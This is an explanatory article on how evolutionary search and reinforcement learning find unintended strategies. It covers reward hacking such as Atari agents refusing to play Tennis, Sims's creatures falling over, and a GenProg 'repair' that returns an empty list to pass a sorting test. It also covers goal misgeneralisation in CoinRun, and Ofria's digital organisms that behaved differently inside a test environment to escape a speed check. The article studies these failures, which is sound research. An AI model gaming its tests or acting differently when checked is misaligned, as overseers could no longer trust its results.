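# Why evolutionary search and reinforcement learning find strategies their designers did not intend

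## Evolved programs, trained networks and the scores that select them

Genetic programming, neuroevolution and reinforcement learning produce strategies that nobody writes by hand. A computer tries candidate strategies, scores each one, and keeps whatever raises the score. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have reported strategies that earn excellent scores without doing what the designers intended.

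Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward through the level. They then made saliency maps, which show the parts of the input that most change a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen.

### The parts of the problem

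The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the system to do, whether or not anything measures it. For Sonic, the goal is roughly to play equally well on new and familiar levels. Song and colleagues trained on 47 levels and tested on 11 others.

The *score* is the number that the method raises. Evolution researchers call it fitness, and reinforcement learning researchers call it reward. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) introduced the Sonic benchmark, in which the total reward is proportional to Sonic's horizontal distance from his starting point, scaled so that reaching the end of any level is worth 9,000. This score differs a little from the goal, because it doesn't indicate when Sonic should turn back.

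The *environment* is everything that responds to the player's actions: the game, its physics, its enemies and its bugs. The *observation* is what the player receives from the environment at each step, here a colour image 320 pixels wide and 224 high. A *policy* is the rule, either a program or a neural network, that turns the observation into an action. In Sonic, an action is a combination of the console's twelve buttons, and only eight combinations are essential. An *agent* is a policy acting in an environment. The *search* is the procedure that proposes policies, scores them and moves towards the ones that score better.

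The search is for a policy π that makes J(π) large, where J(π) is the average total score that π collects over the training levels. The intended goal does not appear in this definition. It affects the search only through the designer's choices of which events earn reward, which game to run, and what to put in the observation, and the designer can get any of these wrong.

### Breeding programs, breeding networks, training networks

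Genetic programming searches over computer programs. In its classic form, each program is a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points and inputs or constants at the tips. The search starts with a population of random trees, then runs and scores each one. High scorers are more likely to become parents. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from another, and mutation replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

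Alan Turing suggested evolving programs in 1950. In 1981 Richard Forsyth evolved small tree-shaped programs that classified crime-scene evidence for the UK Home Office, and a few years later Nichael Cramer published the modern tree-based method. John Koza did the most to establish the field, with a patent in 1988 and a series of four books from 1992. By 2010 he had listed 77 results he considered competitive with human work.

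An older method varies numbers instead of programs. In the early 1960s Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers in Germany created *evolution strategies*, which add random noise to a list of numbers to produce variants, score the variants, and move towards the best. Rechenberg's group used the method to design aircraft wings. When the numbers are the connection weights of a neural network, this is a form of *neuroevolution*, a term that also covers methods that vary the network's wiring.

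In evolutionary search, the designer supplies a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot, for which an intuitive measure of fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The search then breeds from the controllers that took the robot farthest.

Reinforcement learning usually improves a single policy by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes, acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward collected over time. When the policy is a neural network, the adjustment normally follows a gradient, a calculation of how a small change in each weight would affect the expected reward. Evolutionary search needs only a total score at the end of each run, while reinforcement learning uses the rewards along the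 way. Both can still produce unintended strategies, because the intended goal influences either search only through the score.

### What an Atari agent receives and returns

Researchers have applied both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning to the same set of old video games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built an interface around an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The interface turns each game into a standard reinforcement learning problem.

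By default, the agent receives one frame of the game at a time, a grid 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with each pixel in one of 128 colours. It returns one of 18 joystick actions, which combine three horizontal positions, three vertical positions and the button pressed or not. Many games need fewer actions, and the interface can list the minimal set for each game. The reward is usually the change in the game's points since the previous frame. The agent receives no description of the rules. The console shows 60 frames a second, and in the experiments of Bellemare and colleagues the agent acted on every fifth frame, or 12 times a second, until the game ended or five minutes of play had passed.

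*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a later review, gives three reasons why the games make good tests. They are varied, people find them challenging, and an independent party developed them, which keeps out the experimenter's bias. But that independence also means that the scoring was designed for people who already wanted to play, not for a search guided only by points.

Tennis is the clearest case in the original benchmark. An agent can avoid losing points with quite simple behaviour, but it has to do something fairly elaborate before it wins one. Bellemare and colleagues compared their learning agents with crude baselines, such as picking actions at random or repeating one action for the whole game. The learning agents did better in 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy was to take no action, because an agent that does not play receives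 no negative reward. In Tennis, an agent could even stall the game indefinitely by never serving, which is one reason the interface lets researchers cap the number of frames.

### Three routes to an unintended strategy

Refusing to play Tennis is an example of *a gap in the score*. The game works as intended and the interface counts the points correctly, but the behaviour that earns the most points, or that a search can most easily reach, is not the one the designer had in mind. Another example is the virtual creatures that Karl Sims bred for speed in the 1990s, which grew tall and fell over.

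Another source of unintended strategies is *a fault in the environment*. The score would follow the goal well enough if the game or simulator worked as intended, but a bug breaks the connection. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved policy for the arcade game Q\*bert that collected nearly a million points through a bug that kept the game from advancing to its second level.

*Reward hacking*, which many researchers call specification gaming, means raising the score in a way that does not serve the intended goal. The term covers both of these routes, which can be hard to tell apart. For example, when an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point in space, the physicists blamed the search and the search team blamed the physicists' energy model.

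The remaining case is *a cue in the observation*, where the score is right and the environment works, but the policy depends on something that only happened to accompany success during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example from CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates new levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random reachable places, the agent dodged obstacles as competently as before, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

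Suppose policy A heads for the coin and policy B heads for the right-hand end, but the two make exactly the same moves in every training level. Then J(A) = J(B), and changing the reward cannot make their scores differ, so long as the reward depends only on what happens in the game. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), who set out the problem in this general form in *Goal Misgeneralization*, suggest that which policy training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of rule it learns most readily) and on chance, such as the random weights it starts from. The score can distinguish A from B only if training includes levels where they act differently. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

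Fixing an agent's reliance on a cue therefore requires different training conditions, whereas fixing a gap in the score requires a different reward. The two failures also appear at different times. In reward hacking, the agent already scores high during training without meeting the goal, so anyone who watches it play, rather than just checking its score, has a fair chance of noticing. An agent that relies on a cue scores well in training and also does what the designer wanted. Its score and its success at the intended task fall together only when conditions change, and the training runs may show no sign of the problem beforehand.

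*Goal misgeneralisation* is the name for the most striking version of this, in which a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal once conditions change. Langosco and colleagues make the word "competently" precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did under the new conditions:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over possible reward functions R

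P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over possible policies d that need not be optimising anything

Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the true reward is low and the first quantity is, on average, larger than the second. This means that the behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of an arbitrary mechanism, and that the reward it seems to pursue is the wrong one. Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that a little extra tuning would enable it to do the task. They call this notion of capability provisional. Their definition concerns only behaviour and does not require the network to contain a representation of a goal or a "desire" to reach one.

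The same paper uses a single agent to show why competence makes a difference. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world in an order it had to discover, and during training it was accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent navigated as skilfully as before but followed the bot into one penalty after another, even though its observations included its past rewards. Its reward fell well below zero, whereas random behaviour would usually have earned 0 or 1.

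The Sonic timer is an unintended cue, since nothing in the reward favoured attending to a clock, but a network that relies on it may play worse on a new level without pursuing a different goal. The saliency map alone is also weak evidence that the network relies on the timer. In the experiments of *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), changing the displayed score in the Atari game Amidar hurt an agent's play by differing amounts while the saliency maps stayed similar.

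Researchers do not always make these distinctions. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) uses the word "overfit" both for agents that exploit unintended artifacts of their environment and for those that exploit artifacts of their reward function. Lehman and colleagues list one case under faulty fitness functions even though the problem was a cue. Food and poison always alternated, so the evolved networks ignored what the food looked like.

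### A collection of surprises

Many of the best-known stories come from that collection of selected anecdotes. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received more than 90 submissions and chose 27 of them as a "greatest hits". (The journal version that Lehman and colleagues published in 2020 has 32.) The stories represent the work of over 50 researchers and fall into four groups. Two of these, fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing and bugs that evolution exposed, bear directly on exploits. The other two are legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected and results that resemble biology.

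Each story comes from the people who ran the experiment, and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked, which is good evidence that the exploits happened. The cases involve virtual creatures, program repair, lens design and video games, so it is also hard to blame one careless team or one buggy simulator.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that the diversity and abundance of their examples suggest surprise is common in digital evolution. That may be true, but their collection cannot establish it, because the organisers asked for surprises and kept the best of them, and nobody counted the experiments that went to plan.

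Ordinary papers understate the rate of surprises. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers who find an exploit tend to fix the bug, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. The collection, by contrast, overstates the rate, and nobody has measured the size of either error. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners, which would supply the missing denominator but would still depend on researchers' own reports of when they had been surprised.

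## How search selects strategies, and why some ignore the screen

Two groups have evolved Atari players with algorithms simple enough to follow by hand. In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) evolved short programs that turn the screen image into a joystick action. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved the weights of a neural network with a method from the 1970s. Some of the players scored very well while barely using the screen, and one did not use it at all.

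### Breeding a program of 40 nodes

Wilson and colleagues used Cartesian genetic programming, in which a program is a row of numbered nodes instead of a tree. The first three nodes hold the red, green and blue layers of the screen image, each a grid of numbers. The next 40 are program nodes, which evolution can change. Each program node applies one function to the outputs of one or two other nodes.

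The genome is a list of decimal numbers between 0 and 1. Four of them describe each node. Two determine where the node gets its inputs, one determines which function it uses from a fixed set, and the last sets a parameter p, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The functions include arithmetic, comparisons, statistics such as the mean of an image, and operations that cut up or rearrange lists of numbers. A node outputs the result of its function multiplied by p. Suppose a node takes the red layer as input, computes its mean and has p = 0.6. If the red layer averages 0.5 on the current frame, the node outputs 0.3.

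The genome also has one output gene for each joystick action. Each output gene points to a place in the row, and the value there is the preference for that action. The program takes the action with the highest preference. If an output gene points to a whole image, the preference is the image's average, so a program can base a decision on overall brightness without using any of its 40 nodes. The genome for a game that needs all 18 actions has 18 + 4 × 40 = 178 genes. Usually only a small share of the nodes connect to an output. The rest do nothing during play, although earlier work on the method found that they help the search.

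The search then runs as follows:

1. Fill a genome with random numbers, let the program play, and record its total score. This program is the first parent.
2. Make nine copies of the parent. In each copy, replace 10% of the node genes and 60% of the output genes with new random numbers.
3. Let each of the nine offspring play, and record its total score.
4. If an offspring scores at least as high as the parent, it becomes the new parent. Otherwise the parent stays.
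5. Go back to step 2, and stop once 10,000 programs have played, which takes about 1,100 generations.

An offspring replaces its parent when their scores tie, so the genome can keep changing while the score stays the same. Each game ran until it ended or reached 18,000 frames, which is five minutes at the console's normal speed. Wilson and colleagues used an automatic tuning tool on nine of their 61 games to set the mutation rates and the number of offspring. The nine included Kung-Fu Master, Centipede and Boxing, the three games whose programs they examined in detail.

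### Averaging the best of 798 networks

Chrabaszcz and colleagues started from a network with about 1.7 million weights. Its design is almost the same as that of the Deep Q-Network (DQN), the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large share of Atari games. The network receives the last four processed frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and takes the action with the highest output.

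Call the current list of weights θ. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 copies of θ and adds different random noise to each. Copy i has weights θ + σε_i, where ε_i is a list of random numbers and σ sets the size of the noise. Every copy plays one game. The algorithm sorts the copies by score, keeps the noise from the best μ = 50, and moves θ by a weighted mean of that noise:

θ_new = θ + σ · (w_1ε_1 + w_2ε_2 + … + w_με_μ)

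w_i = [log(μ + 0.5) − log(i)] / Σ_j [log(μ + 0.5) − log(j)], with j running from 1 to μ

Here ε_1 is the noise of the best copy, ε_2 that of the second best, and so on. With two parents, the numerator is log 2.5 − log 1 = 0.916 for the best copy and log 2.5 − log 2 = 0.223 for the second. Dividing each by their sum, 1.139, gives w_1 = 0.804 and w_2 = 0.196.

This example works through one update of an invented network with two weights, θ = (0.50, −0.20), using a noise size of σ = 0.1 and four copies.

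| Copy | Noise ε | Weights in play | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (0.60, −0.30) | 200 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0.40, −0.20) | 50 | 4 |
| C | (2, 1) | (0.70, −0.10) | 900 | 1 |
| D | (0, 2) | (0.50, 0.00) | 100 | 3 |

The weighted noise is 0.804 × (2, 1) + 0.196 × (1, −1) = (1.804, 0.608). Multiplying this by σ and adding the result to θ gives the starting weights for the next round, about (0.68, −0.14).

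Only the order of the scores affects the update. If copy C had scored 201 instead of 900, the update would have been the same. With 50 parents, the best copy gets about 8% of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02%, so a single lucky game cannot move the network very far.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on eight games, with three runs per game. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. In each round, one processor tested the current θ and the other 399 tested two copies each, for a total of 798 copies. A game could last up to 25,000 steps and include several lives. They tried between 10 and 400 parents, and the best number varied from game to game.

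Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to find out whether this basic method could match a more specialised evolution strategy from OpenAI. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) had tested that strategy on 51 Atari games in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. It did better than A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, in 23 games and worse in 28. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared the two evolution strategies run by run, the basic method was significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 7.

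### Credit for a game and credit for a move

Neither evolutionary method identifies which of the thousands of decisions in a game helped, whereas reinforcement learning methods try to.

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, estimates the value of single actions. The quantity q(S, A) is the network's prediction of the reward the agent will go on to collect if it takes action A in situation S and then plays well. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* gives the update that follows an action:

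θ ← θ + α · [R + γ · max q̃(S′, a) − q(S, A)] · ∇q(S, A)

R is the reward that came right after the action, and S′ is the situation that followed. The term max q̃(S′, a) is the predicted value of the best next action, taken from a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇q(S, A) is the direction of weight change that raises this one prediction.

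For example, suppose the network predicts 10 points for firing. The agent fires and gets 5 points, the best next action has a predicted value of 12, and γ is 0.9. The prediction should have been 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8, so 10 was 5.8 too low. Training raises the estimate for firing in that situation, even if the agent loses the game a minute later.

Policy-gradient methods, which include A3C, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The agent draws each action at random from its current probabilities, and training makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. The simplest version reinforces every action in a good game equally, so only averaging over many games separates useful moves from useless ones. Practical versions add discounting and an estimate of expected reward, so each action's credit depends more on what happened soon after it.

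Scoring whole games helps when games are long or actions have delayed effects. Salimans and colleagues show that the random error in a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps in a game, while the error of an evolution strategy does not depend on that number. Discounting reduces the policy-gradient error, but it also biases the estimate when an action has effects much later. A whole-game total includes even those late effects. However, their evolution strategy needed three to ten times as much game data to match A3C's final performance on most Atari games.

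The two approaches also explore differently. A policy-gradient agent tries random actions one step at a time, whereas an evolution strategy randomly changes the network's weights, so any odd behaviour that results lasts the whole game. When Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk with an evolution strategy, it sometimes learned to walk sideways or backwards, which they never saw with a policy-gradient method.

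### What a whole-game total favours

In an invented example, two programs play a shooting game. One sits in the safest corner and fires constantly, scoring 1,000 on average. The other dodges bullets well but runs into the enemy once a minute and averages 600. Selection keeps the first program and discards the second, including its ability to dodge. Q-learning estimates the value of each action separately, so it could in principle keep the dodging and correct only the collisions.

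Wilson and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way. Evolution selects programs for their overall performance rather than for individual actions, so a simple policy with a good average can displace a more complex one before the latter has fully developed. They give a similar explanation for why programs stay in safe corners, since moving anywhere else is riskier on average.

Mutation probably also favors simple strategies, although Wilson and colleagues do not discuss this. Each offspring gets new values for 60% of its output genes. If a strategy depends on one output gene, about 40% of the offspring inherit that gene unchanged, but if it depends on five, at most about 1% inherit all five unchanged. A simple strategy is therefore easier to build on, regardless of its score.

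The strategies a search finds also depend on the networks it starts from. Salimans and colleagues found that adding noise to the weights of a standard Atari network often produced a policy that took the same action whatever was on the screen. In games where this happened, selection had almost nothing else to choose from. They largely solved this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of sample frames. This makes an untrained network more sensitive to small changes in the image, so its noisy copies try a wider variety of actions.

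Evolutionary search can also use feedback on individual actions. In *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (2024), programs evolve alongside a critic, a network that estimates the value of actions. For a batch of situations, the critic supplies slightly better actions than the programs chose, and evolution uses these to improve the programs. The method also loads 20 copies of the observation into each program's working memory before it runs, which makes the first operations more likely to use the observation instead of constants.

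### Crouching, hiding and boxing

One program that Wilson and colleagues evolved scored 57,800 points in the fighting game Kung-Fu Master by alternating between a crouching punch and a sideways movement. It usually selected the punch based only on the average pixel value of one colour layer. A few moving fighters hardly change an average over 33,600 pixels, so the preference for punching probably stays about the same whatever the enemies do. The punch defeats the attackers, crouching avoids about half the bullets, and moving sideways sometimes dodges attacks at close range.

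It's debatable whether this counts as a failure. One of the researchers tried the strategy by hand, did better than when playing normally, and now attacks only with crouching punches. The program succeeds if the goal is to do well at Kung-Fu Master. But the designers might instead want a player that has learned to read its opponents, and the score doesn't measure that. Wilson and colleagues call the simplicity of some of their programs disconcerting, because the programs don't seem to have learned about the game.

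In Centipede, a program from early in the search repeated a single action, pushing the joystick down and left with the button pressed. This moved the player to the bottom left corner, which is safe from most enemies, and kept it firing. Every other output was a constant zero, so nothing on the screen affected its play. Later programs used the screen to dodge an approaching enemy, but most returned to the same routine afterwards.

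Wilson and colleagues compared their average scores over five runs with published results. In the table below, the deep reinforcement learning column gives the lowest and highest scores among five methods. HyperNEAT is a form of neuroevolution in which a small evolved network generates the weights of a larger one.

| Game | Human tester | Deep reinforcement learning | HyperNEAT | Evolved programs |
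|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,736 | 24,288 to 40,835 | 7,720 | 57,400 |
| Centipede | 11,963 | 1,997 to 4,881 | 25,275 | 24,708 |
| Boxing | 4.3 | 37.3 to 77.3 | 16.4 | 38.4 |
| Breakout | 31.8 | 369 to 767 | 2.8 | 13.2 |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 1,326 to 39,097 | 716 | 724 |
| Enduro | 309.6 | −82.5 to 2,077 | 93.6 | 56.8 |
| Tennis | −8.9 | −7.8 to 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

The evolved programs did best in games where a safe position or a single strong attack helps a lot. They did badly in Breakout, where the player has to follow a ball. In Tennis they scored exactly 0 in every run, which is consistent with the refusal to play described earlier and is higher than the professional human tester's score.

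Boxing is the clearest exception. The evolved program advances on its opponent with a series of jabs, places its punches according to where the opponent is, and pins it against the ropes. The program is more complex than the ones for Kung-Fu Master and Centipede and does more with the image, although all three came from the same algorithm, with 40 nodes and selection by whole-game score. Selection by whole-game score can therefore produce a player that reacts to the screen, but it will also keep one that doesn't if a fixed routine scores well enough.

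### Stuck in a good-enough routine

The evolution strategy had similar trouble, although its policy was far larger than a 40-node program. In the underwater shooter Seaquest, most runs produced a submarine that dived to the bottom and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something. It did not respond to running out of oxygen, and soon died. In the racing game Enduro, the agent accelerated down the middle of the road and bounced back whenever it hit a car. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had used virtual batch normalisation throughout, so unresponsive starting networks cannot be the whole explanation.

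They describe both routines as local optima, meaning policies that score better than all similar policies. The routines are easy to reach and score far above random play. From there, a small change to the weights usually lowers the score, and the 50 best copies are mostly slight variations on the same routine. More training often helped elsewhere. Moving from the equivalent of one hour to five improved the score significantly in 16 of 24 cases, but scores also tended to plateau for long periods.

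The three Seaquest runs finished with average scores of 2,850, 1,203 and 947, and the three Pong runs with 21, 11 and −10. The differences between runs of the same game were due only to chance, so a single evolved agent is poor evidence of what a method can find.

*Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) counts how often a search gets stuck on a small programming task rather than a game. The experiment evolved 1,000 separate populations of 500 programs for 200 generations each. In 529 of them, the best program passed 75% of the test cases and got no further. Three populations solved the task. The task was chosen to be hard for the system, so the rate is weak evidence about genetic programming in general. But the selection method compares programs on individual test cases and not just on their totals, which is evidently not enough to prevent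 local optima.

Reinforcement learning also gets stuck. In the road-crossing game Freeway, the evolved programs averaged 28.2 points, close to the human tester's 29.6, while both versions of A3C in the comparison scored 0.1. The explanation based on whole-game totals fits the evolved programs well, but Wilson and colleagues did not test it by evolving the same programs with step-by-step credit. Their programs also differ from deep networks in size, available functions and amount of training.

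### Controllers that play from noise

A policy can ignore the screen by simply repeating one action. It can also carry out a long, varied sequence of moves without using the screen, provided the game unfolds exactly the same way each time.

Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues tested for this directly in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (2014). They applied four neuroevolution algorithms to 61 games and gave the networks three kinds of input: a map of the objects on the screen, which the researchers had identified by hand, the raw pixels, and random noise. The noise came from a fixed seed, so the same sequence of random patterns came up in every game.

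The noise contains no information about the enemies, but a network can use it to keep time. The pattern at step 200 is the same in every game, so a network can evolve to fire when that pattern appears. If the game always plays out identically, that shot will always hit the same target. The researchers included the noise to measure how much of the networks' success could come from memorising moves. According to Wilson and colleagues, the noise controllers did best in 7 of the 61 games, while controllers that received raw pixels did best in 5.

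Atari 2600 games were meant to be less predictable. Hausknecht and Stone explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers commonly generated pseudo-random numbers with a small circuit-like routine that always started from the same value. The routine advanced once per frame, including during the title screen. People wait for unpredictable lengths of time before starting to play, so each game began from a different number. If an emulator always starts play at the same instant, every game begins in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome.

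*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, by Marlos Machado and colleagues, describes an algorithm called the Brute, which deliberately exploits the fact that the game never varies. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and the resulting score, and one try is enough to establish a sequence's exact score. The Brute then replays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to look for improvements. Although it learns no general rule for playing, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games under an earlier test procedure.

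### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions* to stop memorised sequences from working. At each time step, the environment sometimes ignores the agent's new action and repeats the one before:

A_t = a with probability 1 − ς

A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς

Here a is the action the agent has chosen, A_t is the action the game receives, and ς is the stickiness, set to 0.25. A new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time and one frame late about 19% of the time. Most agents hold each choice for four frames, so the chance that a choice never takes effect in that time is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. An agent that watches the screen can easily correct for these small delays. A memorised sequence can't adapt, and if it contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.3%.

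Machado and colleagues ran the Brute, DQN and an older learning method on five games, each for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. Without sticky actions, the Brute had the highest average score of the three in both Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, its average fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's average changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

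Other ways of adding randomness have drawbacks. Many researchers start each game with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. This changes the starting state, but methods like the Brute still do well because the rest of the game is as predictable as before. In Freeway the idle steps have no effect. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used up to 30 idle steps, and two of their three longer Seaquest runs with the OpenAI method still produced the same score in all 30 test games. Another option is to replace some actions with random ones, but in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can mean falling off the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can cancel a jump by changing its action before it reaches the edge.

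Training with some randomness also helps. Hausknecht and Stone compared a network evolved in the predictable games with one evolved under small random disturbances. Machado and colleagues report that the first network scored higher when nothing varied but did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness.

A high score under sticky actions rules out a long memorised sequence, but it does not show that the agent is responding to the screen. If an agent always chooses the same action, as the early Centipede program does, repeating its previous action changes nothing. Wilson and colleagues randomly repeated actions with a probability of 0.25 in their experiments, and both the Centipede routine and the Kung-Fu Master routine still evolved.

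### Evolved Atari players in 2025

Machado and colleagues proposed a stickiness of 0.25 as the standard for both training and testing, and built it into the software. But researchers can turn it off, and practice still varies. In *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution*, O'Connor, Nash and colleagues (2025) trained with stickiness off and turned it on only to test the finished policies.

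The policies are very small, with only 875 adjustable parameters in the best-scoring version. A mathematical transform, similar to the one used in image compression, reduces each frame to 15,625 numbers that describe its broad patterns, and the method sets the smallest of these to zero. A formula then turns the numbers into preferences for six actions. An evolution strategy adjusts the formula's parameters over 5,000 generations, learning which combinations of changes tend to work.

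In the predictable game, 50 runs of that version averaged 1,993.5 points, and the best run reached 4,065. O'Connor and colleagues compare this with 1,449.7 for DQN, which has about 1.7 million parameters. With sticky actions, the average fell to 464.6, a loss of 77%. The most robust of the six versions they tested dropped 52%, from 2,084.5 to 1,006.1.

The loss of three-quarters of the score under sticky actions is hard to call limited, as O'Connor and colleagues do, and it is evidence against their conclusion that the policies are robust. They had reasoned beforehand that a memorising policy would struggle under sticky actions, while a reasonable one would lose only some of its score. These policies do process the screen at every step, but every training game started from the same state and had no randomness, so evolution could reward responses that worked only for the exact sequence of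 frames in those games. The comparison with DQN also uses scores from predictable games. With sticky actions, even the most robust version scores below DQN's 1,449.7, though this comparison is not quite like for like because DQN earned that score with random starts and no sticky actions.

Newer evolved programs for other games can rely much more on the screen. The Tetris programs in *EvoViM* (2026) calculate the state of the board from the current pixels and pass it to the model playing the game. In one test game outside the training set, a program calculated the height of each column, located the falling piece, and suggested moving it two columns left before dropping it.

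## When the score rewards something other than the goal

A policy can respond to everything on the screen and still miss the intended goal, because the score may reward something else. Designers usually pick a sensible score that success would raise, and then the search finds something else that raises it.

### How a sensible measure comes apart from its goal

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks lifts that face off the table by the height of one block. The agent instead turned the red block upside down, which lifts the same face by about as much.

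The reward looks sensible because a correct stack always earns it, but a search can exploit it unless only correct stacks earn it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Each condition rules out some wrong ways of scoring well. People easily leave one out because they would never consider the behaviour it excludes.

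The same thing happens in engineering. Lehman and colleagues report a lens system, evolved by Christian Gagné's team, that performed twice as well as two families of designs previously thought likely to be optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Researchers also used GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs, on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

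Returning an empty list is also much easier than sorting. Lehman and colleagues argue that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, and they connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. They think mismatches between the score and the goal are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers.

### Creatures that fell over

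In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated physical world. Evolution shaped both their bodies and the networks that controlled their joints. For movement on land, Sims wanted creatures that pushed themselves along with limbs or wriggled like snakes. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds.

Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid. They toppled at the start of the test, and some turned somersaults to keep moving.

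Taller creatures could score higher because their centre of mass moved further when they fell. Suppose a rigid pole 10 metres tall topples over without its base slipping. Its centre of mass moves 5 metres horizontally, an average of 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. The genome in Sims's system stored the dimensions of each block as numbers, so a single mutation could make a creature taller. Walking requires several joints to work together, which small random changes are probably much less likely to produce.

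Anyone who watches the creatures move can see the trick, but it does not show in the speed figure. Sims changed the test so that each creature first settled under gravity, with its muscles switched off and no friction, and its movement counted only after its centre of mass stopped sinking. Later runs produced creatures that crawled, hopped and shuffled.

Sims guarded his other scores in similar ways. For swimming, he scored creatures by their greatest distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles earned little. He also gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so one big push at the start was not enough. When he later had pairs of creatures compete for a cube, he made taller ones start farther from it, which made it harder to win by falling on the cube.

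Fixing one loophole can open another. In a different simulator, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump as high as possible, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most successful creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a run produced a tall tower that did not move. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest.

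Some creatures now seemed to jump almost ten times higher. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. This counted as a high jump because the new score measured the height of the block that had been lowest at the start, which was the foot.

### Organisms that "played dead"

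Charles Ofria's digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves. Those that copied themselves faster left more descendants, though the system had no formula for choosing among them. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster, and so copy itself faster.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand frequent harmful mutations, separately from any gains in speed, so he tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

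At first the replication rates stayed constant, as Ofria intended. Then they began to rise, which the test should have prevented. He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in their normal environment. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. The system deleted the mutants that replicated quickly on those inputs and kept the rest, so the behavior could evolve without the organisms understanding the test.

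Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Some organisms performed the speed-up tasks only part of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test without showing the extra speed. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

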